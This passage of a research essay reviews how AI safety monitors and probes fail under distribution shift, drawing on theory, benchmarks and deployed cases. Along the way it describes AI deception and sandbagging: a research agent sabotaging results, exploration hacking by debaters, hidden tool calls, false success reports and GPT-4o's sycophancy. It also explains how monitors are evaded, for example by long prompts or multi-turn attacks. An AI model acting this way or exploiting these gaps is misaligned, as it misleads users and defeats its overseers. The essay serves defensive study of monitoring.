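The bound holds only if the search finds the maximum. As in ordinary training, developers have to replace the count of disagreements with a smooth surrogate loss. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that existing surrogates are not consistent for this task. Even with unlimited data, the critic that does best on the surrogate may not have the largest discrepancy, so the resulting error estimate can be too low.

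An example with Detectron's surrogate loss shows how this happens. Suppose a guard model has four labels and an input is twice as common under Q as under P. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the guard model on this input. With equal weight on both terms, the surrogate loss is lowest when the critic gives the guard model's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other three labels 2/9. The guard model's label is still the most likely, so the critic agrees. With only two labels, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3 and the critic disagrees, so a monitor that only classifies inputs as harmful or harmless does not have this particular problem.

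Marchant and colleagues designed a consistent surrogate. On a range of image benchmarks, it found a larger discrepancy than earlier surrogates in almost 80% of cases. Even with a better search, choosing the set of critics remains difficult. If old and new inputs are as easy to separate as they were in Leong's study, a flexible enough critic can agree with the monitor on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones, making the bound 100%. A narrower set of critics gives a smaller bound but may leave out the correct rule.

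### Counting mistakes when labels keep coming

Labels from deployment remove much of this guesswork. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time. The monitor gives a verdict on each, somebody supplies the correct label, and the monitor updates. The theory doesn't assume that inputs come from any distribution, so it doesn't require P and Q to match.

Suppose the monitor has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is always right. It classifies each post by a majority vote of the remaining rules, then discards every rule that turns out to be wrong. Whenever the vote is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining rules. At most 500 are left after one mistake, 250 after two, and 1 after nine. So the monitor makes at most nine mistakes, however many posts it classifies, even if an opponent writes every post.

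If no rule is perfect, the usual measure is regret, the number of mistakes the monitor makes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. A standard method gives each rule a weight, reduces the weight of rules that err, and follows a rule drawn at random according to the weights. With N rules and T posts, its expected regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 rules, that is about 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 posts and 1,860 in a million. The total grows, but the rate of extra mistakes falls from 1.9% to 0.19%.

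These bounds depend on having a limited number of rules. If the rules are thresholds on a continuous line, an opponent can always place the next post in the gap where the threshold might still lie. Some threshold then fits either label, so the opponent can make every verdict wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues note that for intervals, even letting the online learner abstain does not solve this problem. Labelling is also demanding, because someone has to judge each input soon after the monitor does. Leong points out that in production, labels typically do not arrive in real time.

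### When a few mistakes are tolerable

Regret bounds limit the number of mistakes but not the damage that each one does. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) isolates the case where this does not matter. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to gather data and retrain. Let v be the largest difference that a single decision can make, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to come within about

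$$v\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

of the total value that an aligned system would achieve over T decisions.

On a forum where a wrong verdict costs at most $1 and the delay is 100 posts, this comes to $100,000 over a million posts, leaving out constants, or 10 cents a post. Over 100 million posts it is 1 cent a post. When players invent new slang, the monitor does badly until it adapts, and the total already includes that cost.

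Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training objective, which for a monitor means correct labels. The proof covers only convex losses, though Christiano argues informally that a similar bound should hold for neural networks, relative to the best model that training can find. The definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or take control before the next update. Even a low-stakes setting can be unsafe. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in many small steps, none of which people understand well enough to label correctly.

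### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds one around the low-stakes condition. The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and the winner receives a reward. The judge that picks the winner is a model that imitates human judgement.

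The argument has four steps. First, training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. Second, at that point the agent errs in at most a small share ε′ of cases. Third, continued training keeps this share below a slightly larger ε in deployment. Fourth, an error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third step replaces the assumption that Q equals P. Debates assess every answer and action during deployment, and the agent trains on the results at regular intervals, so it faces the same incentives as before. Debate thus supplies the steady stream of labels that people could not. Because debate is itself imperfect, the regret becomes roughly

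$$v\,k\,\sqrt{T}+v\,\varepsilon' T.$$

Per decision, the first term fades as T grows, but the second stays at vε′ indefinitely.

For the last step, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes several further debates, and then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent coordinates its remaining errors to do as much harm as possible. If it takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs in 0.1% of them, it can use 10 bad actions for sabotage. The argument then succeeds only if effective sabotage would take more than 10.

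It also matters whether the 0.1% applies to every run or only on average. If it applies only on average, 1,000 runs could include 10,000 errors, enough to make every action in one run a bad one. The UK AISI research agenda (2025) makes this point about learning-theory guarantees in general. These guarantees usually provide a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop the agent from coordinating across runs.

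The first step needs an assumption that nobody can yet verify. A model might avoid strategies that would earn a high reward so that training does not reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. For instance, a debater could consistently withhold a good counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, so the debates would look settled even though the model was not playing its best. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. One of their ideas is to train one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not holding back. They acknowledge that robust guarantees of this kind do not exist and that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

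Even with such guarantees, the case fails if a single error can do irreversible harm. The regret bound still allows such an error, and retraining happens only after the harm is done. The majority-vote monitor has the same weakness, since its guarantee of at most nine mistakes does not rule out a disastrous first one. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach by having candidate actions debated before the agent carries any of them out, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also suggest that some important work, including research on how to align later systems, could be low-stakes under careful conditions. A filter for weapons instructions is not low-stakes, because retraining cannot take back a recipe that the chatbot has already sent.

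## Controlled experiments on safety monitors

Under the theorems, a monitor can be nearly perfect under P and useless under Q, but they don't predict how often this happens to real monitors. Experiments can measure this if researchers know exactly what a monitor was trained on, which they usually don't for commercial guard models. Developers train these models on very large safety datasets, so when one recognises an unusual new attack, outsiders can't tell whether it generalised or had been trained on similar examples.

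### Seven kinds of failure kept out of training

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and the labels come from a second model's scores of how harmful each reply was. The training data leave out seven kinds of failure, each of which has its own test set.

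To build a guard model, they fine-tuned an ordinary language model to classify these conversations. They then set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the training distribution. The table shows the recall of a guard model based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 784 | 90.8% |
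| Controlling | Subtly steers users into behaviour that harms them | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with prompts from Jailbroken and StrongREJECT | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to hide it | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses software tools, for instance to email a user's data | 1,488 | 2.8% |
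| Missing tools | Claims success although a tool failed or did not exist | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but that average includes the familiar type of harm. Average recall on the seven unfamiliar types alone is 31.3%, whereas the monitor catches nine in ten harmful conversations of the familiar type at the same threshold.

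The spread across test sets matters more than the average. Controlling replies are a variation on the bad advice in the training data, while the three test sets at the bottom involve tools or code. Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with tool calls. In training, the calls always succeed and the conversations are labelled safe, so the guard model treats a lie about a failed call as safe too. The labels don't contradict that rule, because these failures lie outside, or almost outside, the support of the labelled data.

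The underlying language models had probably read about most of the seven kinds of failure in pretraining, so only the labels were new to them. Feng and colleagues also had a language model check samples of the data for the property that defines each test set. It found the property in at least 92.8% of every test set. In the guard model's training data, it found the controlling property in 7.8% of conversations and each of the others in less than 3%. Feng and colleagues attributed most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some are real, though, the guard model did best on the failure that was least new to it, and the 82.7% figure overstates how well it handles new failures.

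### Detectors for unfamiliar conversations

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is harmful. Feng and colleagues added detectors that instead estimate how much the conversation differs from the training data. For one detector, they fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations and used its average perplexity per token (a word or part of a word) as the score. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text.

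The other detector uses the guard model's internal activations. It takes the vector a from the final layer at the last token and computes the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these vectors over the safe training conversations. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which safe conversations hardly vary. The combined monitor adds a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar harm, so they needed no unfamiliar examples to tune it.

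With both detectors, the reported average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average for the seven unfamiliar kinds alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the improvement was on the test sets for jailbreaks (46.3% to 70.0%) and scheming (37.1% to 51.4%). Recall on the two tool-use sets and on insecure code stayed below 3%. Perplexity is a poor signal for lies about tools because only a few words in the conversation are unusual, and averaging over the whole text hides them. The Mahalanobis detector alone did a little better on these three sets, but its best result was 8.5%, on hidden tool calls.

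This gain is modest. A developer could get most of it by tolerating more false alarms, since the guard model alone reached an average of 44.1% when allowed to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations. Two other ideas did worse. Taking the highest score from five separately trained guard models brought no improvement, because the five made nearly the same mistakes. Feng and colleagues also had a model trained without safety labels score conversations against a written constitution. Built on Gemma 2 9B, it caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, five times the guard model's share, but only half of the familiar harm. Built on the other five base models, it scored safe conversations so erratically that it caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate.

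The detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, which would make the monitor unusable for Swahili speakers. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define what is familiar reduced the Mahalanobis version's rate to 7.6%, while its average recall on harm stayed at 44.8%.

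That remedy depends on somebody noticing the new traffic and confirming that it is harmless. It also makes all Swahili look familiar, which leaves mostly the guard model to catch harm in Swahili. MOOD doesn't test whether the guard model can do this, because all of its Swahili conversations are safe. A guard model that understood no Swahili and passed everything would also raise no false alarms on them.

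### Larger models and more varied training data

Larger guard models had only modestly better recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds. The average rose from 21.5% for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% for the one with 32 billion, and from 21.4% to 32.9% between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model reached 29.9% when combined with both detectors, slightly above the largest Qwen2.5 model alone. All six guard models scored 0.0% on insecure code.

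Larger monitors did not always perform better. With both detectors, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 monitor averaged 33.3%, compared with 39.2% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which were the same for all model sizes, did not suit the largest model.

The other obvious remedy is more varied training data, which commercial guard models have. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the unfamiliar test sets to the training data and measuring recall on the rest. Simply comparing recall before and after would be misleading, because some of the sets resemble each other. For example, training on one kind of tool deception helps with the other kind, but that doesn't show that variety itself improves generalisation.

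They therefore compared two arrangements, both of which benefit from such resemblances. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six failures added to the original data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model with all six failures added. If variety itself helps, the single model should catch conversations that none of the six does. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

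| Failure absent from training | Original data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Data diversity clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but did little for the rest. Only the results on scheming improved for all six base models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone.

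The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of diversity. Each of the six models in the union has its own 1% false alarm rate, so the union could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. Whatever the cause, training on all but one kind of failure raised average recall from 31.3% to 51.8%, a bigger improvement than the detectors brought. A developer who has examples of six kinds of failure should train on them, but they can teach a monitor very little about a seventh, as the results for insecure code show.

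### Probes on reworded prompts

MOOD's guard models read a conversation's text. Activation probes read a chatbot's internal states instead, and might generalise better if those states represent harm itself and not merely the wording of a request. Companies already use probes on commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini. In an early test reported in *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were over 98% accurate on prompts like those in training, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources.

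In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading the activations of 15 chatbots. One was Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and for harmless training prompts. They also trained classifiers that don't use the chatbot at all. The simplest counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones.

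The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On held-out prompts from the training sources, every activation monitor scored at least 0.998, and the word-frequency classifier scored between 0.96 and 0.98. By the usual standard, the activation monitors were better, and all of them looked ready for use.

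The shifted test had 2,248 reworded requests. Most came from SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak, and 236 were harmless instructions with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.75 and beat Latent Guard on all 15 chatbots. The classifier was trained on 2,000 examples of each class and Latent Guard usually on 100, but Latent Guard reached only 0.65 when Mishra and colleagues gave it the same 2,000.

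A linear probe trained on the 2,000 examples did better, at 0.81, as did a classifier that used a general-purpose numerical summary of each prompt and no activations, at 0.79. The probes were still somewhat useful under this shift, but access to the chatbot's internal states gave them little advantage overall.

The share of harmful prompts a monitor catches also depends on where in the conversation it reads the activations. The chatbots refused a median of 32% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged harmless prompts as often as the chatbot refused them. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it read the activations at the end of the user's request, and 44% when it read them just before the reply began.

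The later reading mostly detects whether the chatbot is about to refuse, even though it appears to improve on the chatbot's own judgement. Mishra and colleagues checked this with prompts on which two chatbots disagreed. The later reading tended to follow each chatbot's own decision, while the earlier one hardly did. A monitor that follows the chatbot's decision is least useful on harmful requests that the chatbot will answer, which is where a monitor matters most. Some of the apparent improvement also came from counting refusals by looking for set phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts, none of which contained such a phrase, only 13 gave harmful help.

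### A new model and a new dataset

Developers replace chatbots every few months, and a probe trained on one model might fail on the next. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each and to a reasoning model made by training the same base model on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

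The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless ones use the same alarming words as harmful ones (for example, killing a Python process and killing a person). The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, which changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

The activations themselves had changed a good deal. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos explains why this did so little damage. A linear probe's score is

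$$w\cdot x+b,$$

where x is the vector of activations, w the probe's weights and b a constant, so any movement at right angles to w leaves the score as it was. If rotation alone determined how much separation between the classes the probe lost, a turn of 30 degrees would leave it with cos 30°, or 87%. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the angle predicted in every case. It seems that part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores.

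Changing the prompts, by contrast, made the probes less accurate. On OR-Bench, another public set of harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones, the base models' probes had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84. Their thresholds transferred much less well. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

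AUROC hides this problem because it measures only how well a monitor ranks prompts, while a monitor in use also needs a threshold. Mishra and colleagues also found that thresholds that flagged about 1% of familiar harmless prompts flagged 30% to 40% of the reworded harmless ones. Recalibrating the threshold helps if the ranking is still good, but it requires labelled examples from the new source.

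Part of the drop on OR-Bench may come from the labels rather than the probes. XSTest's labels record what a sensible chatbot should refuse, whereas OR-Bench's come from its own moderation process. If the two disagree about some kinds of prompt, the target judgement changed along with the inputs, and no single threshold would fit both sets. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of a shift is an unreliable guide to its harm, since a large rotation of the activations did no harm here but changing from one set of English prompts to another did.

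Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found an even starker failure between two datasets. They trained probes on WildGuardMix to predict whether a reasoning model would give a harmful answer. On prompts from Aegis, the AUROC ranged from 0.88 for one model to 0.31 for another, which means that the second model's probe usually scored harmless cases above harmful ones. They then used labelled Aegis data to train a small classifier on how the same probe's score changed during the model's reasoning. For the model with the AUROC of 0.31, this classifier reached 0.93. The probe's scores therefore contained useful information about the Aegis prompts, but learning how to use it took labels from the new distribution.

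### A classifier that lost half its score

A shared task produced a similar result under a much larger shift. In the 2026 edition of PAN, an annual text-analysis contest, teams had to classify an AI system's written reasoning as safe or unsafe. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, Condrey (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on the training data. The model scored 0.834 on validation data similar to the training set and 0.448 on the official test.

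The measure is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so the classifier had lost essentially all of its learned ability to tell them apart.

The organisers had changed almost everything between the training and test sets. The training examples were in a single language and had 40 to 56 steps of reasoning, while the test examples covered more than 15 languages and averaged five steps. Condrey reports both scores for three other methods, and their scores all fell too. A word-frequency classifier dropped from 0.793 to 0.500 and ended up ahead of XLM-RoBERTa, as in the experiment with Latent Guard.

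Condrey calls this a "validation illusion", in which validation scores favour features that exist only in the training data. In his table, the two methods that were weakest in validation were also weakest in the test, which does not support his statement that the method with the best validation score had the worst test score. It is safer to conclude that validation predicted neither the size of the drop nor which method would do best on the test.

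Relying less on the training data worked better. Condrey asked Claude Sonnet whether the original request was harmful and searched the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages. This scored 0.640, and adding further verdicts from language models raised the score to 0.660, which placed third of seven. The winning team scored 0.75. Much of the performance of Condrey's later systems came from Claude's general training, which a guarantee about the contest's labelled examples does not cover.

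### More labels from the same distribution

These results weaken the case for trusting a monitor in deployment on the basis of low error in familiar tests. They do not contradict consistency, because the experiments measured finite models trained on finite data and the failures occurred under Q.

A direct test of consistency keeps the distribution fixed and enlarges the training set. Wu and Wei (2026) ran an unusually large test of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built six datasets on topics such as false statements, harmful requests and policy violations, with up to a million labels each, and trained probes on 20 language models using from 32 to a million labels. They tested every probe on 36,000 further examples from the same dataset.

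Their measure of error is 1 minus the AUROC. With N for the language model's size in billions of parameters and D for the number of labels, the following formula fits the results well:

$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N},\qquad E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The error starts at 0.5, the rate for random guessing, and falls with more labels towards a floor E(N) that depends on the model. For probes on the Qwen2.5 models that judge whether statements are true, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. With these values, the formula predicts an error of about 0.14 for a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels, and 0.10 with 100,000. Increasing the number of labels to a million lowers the error by less than 0.01.

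The error levels off as labels are added, which fits the theory, in which more labels reduce only the estimation error. Larger models level off at a lower error on the same examples, so unavoidable disagreement about labels can't explain all of the remaining error. With a million labels, the error was 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.056 for the largest. Most of the smallest model's remaining error therefore came from information that its activations lacked or that the probe didn't extract.

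Wu and Wei's curves describe performance under P. Deployment depends on performance under Q, and there is little evidence on how that changes as the training set grows. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a classifier on growing subsets of WildGuardMix and tested it on Aegis. Performance rose steeply over the first few thousand examples and then hardly at all. The shift itself may have limited performance, or the classifier may have learned all it could from WildGuardMix. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents trained on 60% and then 80% of the same two sources, with fixed tests on both familiar and new sources. Scores on the familiar test hardly changed. With the monitor close to saturation, a one-third increase in training data is too small to reveal a trend.

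Mishra and colleagues covered a wider range, with 100, 500 and 2,000 examples of each class. The mix of sources varied somewhat with size, so P was not quite constant. On reworded prompts, some results improved with more examples and others got worse, but AUROC on familiar prompts was at least 0.998 at every size and did not reveal these changes. For activations read at the end of the request, the best AUROC on reworded prompts rose from 0.77 with 500 examples per class to 0.81 with 2,000. A linear probe reading activations just before the reply caught 40% of harmful reworded prompts with 100 examples per class, 36% with 500 and 30% with 2,000. Mishra and colleagues explain that the extra labels drew this probe away from the chatbot's own decision to refuse, which had been the more useful signal on reworded prompts.

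Adding only the kind of data that is easy to collect can also have mixed effects. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on small numbers of spam emails, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. With one to ten spam examples, the extra ordinary emails raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on similar emails and lowered it by 3 points on spam text messages. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the gain on emails shrank to 1.5 points and the loss on text messages grew to 6. This experiment changes the proportion of spam in training as well as the amount of data, so it isn't a test of consistency.

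No published experiment appears to have held P exactly fixed, increased the number of labels over several orders of magnitude while the error under P was still falling, and measured the error under a fixed Q at every step. Wu and Wei's datasets would suit such an experiment because their jailbreak set contains the same requests as their set of plain harmful and harmless requests. One could train on the plain versions and test on both.

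## Evidence from deployed systems

Distribution shift in a deployed product comes from its users rather than from an experimenter's choice. Google and OpenAI have each described how one of their learned systems performed in real use. A third case is a hospital sepsis alarm that researchers have spent years checking. The alarm is unrelated to chatbots, but it is useful evidence because medical records usually show afterwards which patients had sepsis, so researchers can count many of its misses.

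### Gemini's misuse probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes activation probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 examples. Of these, 41 were attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, and none was a long prompt, although Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

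Before release, the team tested the probes on prompts of the kind they expected in production. They made long prompts by surrounding short requests, some harmful and some harmless, with public code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The team discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data, and keeping them would have made the probes look better than they were.

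| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| New probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
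| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. Suppose each token of an attack scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. If 100 attack tokens come with 100 harmless ones, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With a million harmless tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the attack. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but the combined weight of a million harmless tokens can still exceed that of a hundred attack tokens, even if each harmless token has a small weight.

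The new probe computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. In the example, that score is 5, however much code surrounds the attack. Averaging over several tokens matters because a few in a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. When the team had an attention probe use its highest-scoring single tokens instead, it missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

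Adding code around an attack doesn't change the correct verdict, so this is covariate shift, and it moves the inputs outside the training support. The rolling window addresses this shift by making the features of a long prompt resemble those of a short one. This worked without long training examples, but only because the designers already knew that length was the problem.

Training on long prompts also worked. The two attention probes in the table share an architecture. The one also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, while the other missed 87.9%. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the team preferred the new architecture.

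The new probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training data included a few multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their main results vary the training data only by adding long prompts, so they don't show how much a few thousand multi-turn examples would have helped.

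Google has put misuse probes into live versions of Gemini. In tests, a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. These figures come from constructed test sets, so they estimate how the probes would do against real attackers who write similar prompts.

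Later work has not removed the general problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026) tested probes that describe each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference inputs. This method raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when the probes were transferred from one set of maths problems to another, but it made almost no difference for probes that imitate a guard model (0.78 either way).

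### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

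The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

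The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, such as to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' ratings had probably amplified the effect because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

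This is mainly evidence of a wrong target. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, which isn't the same as the answer being good for them. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs-up has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8-0.2w,\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.5+0.3w.$$

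The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.6, even if each signal measures its own target perfectly. Collecting more ratings would not change this result.

The A/B test supports the same conclusion. Its participants were real ChatGPT users asking their own questions, so their conversations should have been close to those of the full release. If the failure had come from a difference between test users and other users, the test group would have had good reason to like answers that the wider public disliked. OpenAI instead says its measurements did not track sycophancy in enough detail. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which a test of a few days can't measure.

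There is also some evidence of distribution shift. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in such advice than in help with a spreadsheet formula. Training also shifted the model's own answers towards answers that scored well on the combined reward, which is how overoptimisation arises. OpenAI has published no curves of reward against quality, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from errors that optimisation exposed and how much came from the choice of reward signals.

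There may also be no single correct target. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, notes that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's remedies were mostly changes to its release process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even based on testers' impressions when the A/B results look good. It did not propose collecting more labels of the same kind as before.

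### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells medical-records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays. The model gave alerts for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a recall of 33%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

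Singh traced the gap to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which differ between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides defined sepsis differently.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much a sepsis model's performance depends on when its scores are taken, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before any sign of treatment. The patients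 and the model were the same each time, so a change of hospital can't explain the fall. Much of the model's apparent performance came from data that clinicians generated after they suspected sepsis.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

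Epic released a second version in 2022 that changed the definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), and let hospitals train the model on their own records. So Epic changed the target and gave hospitals a way to bring P closer to Q.

The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, the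 new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

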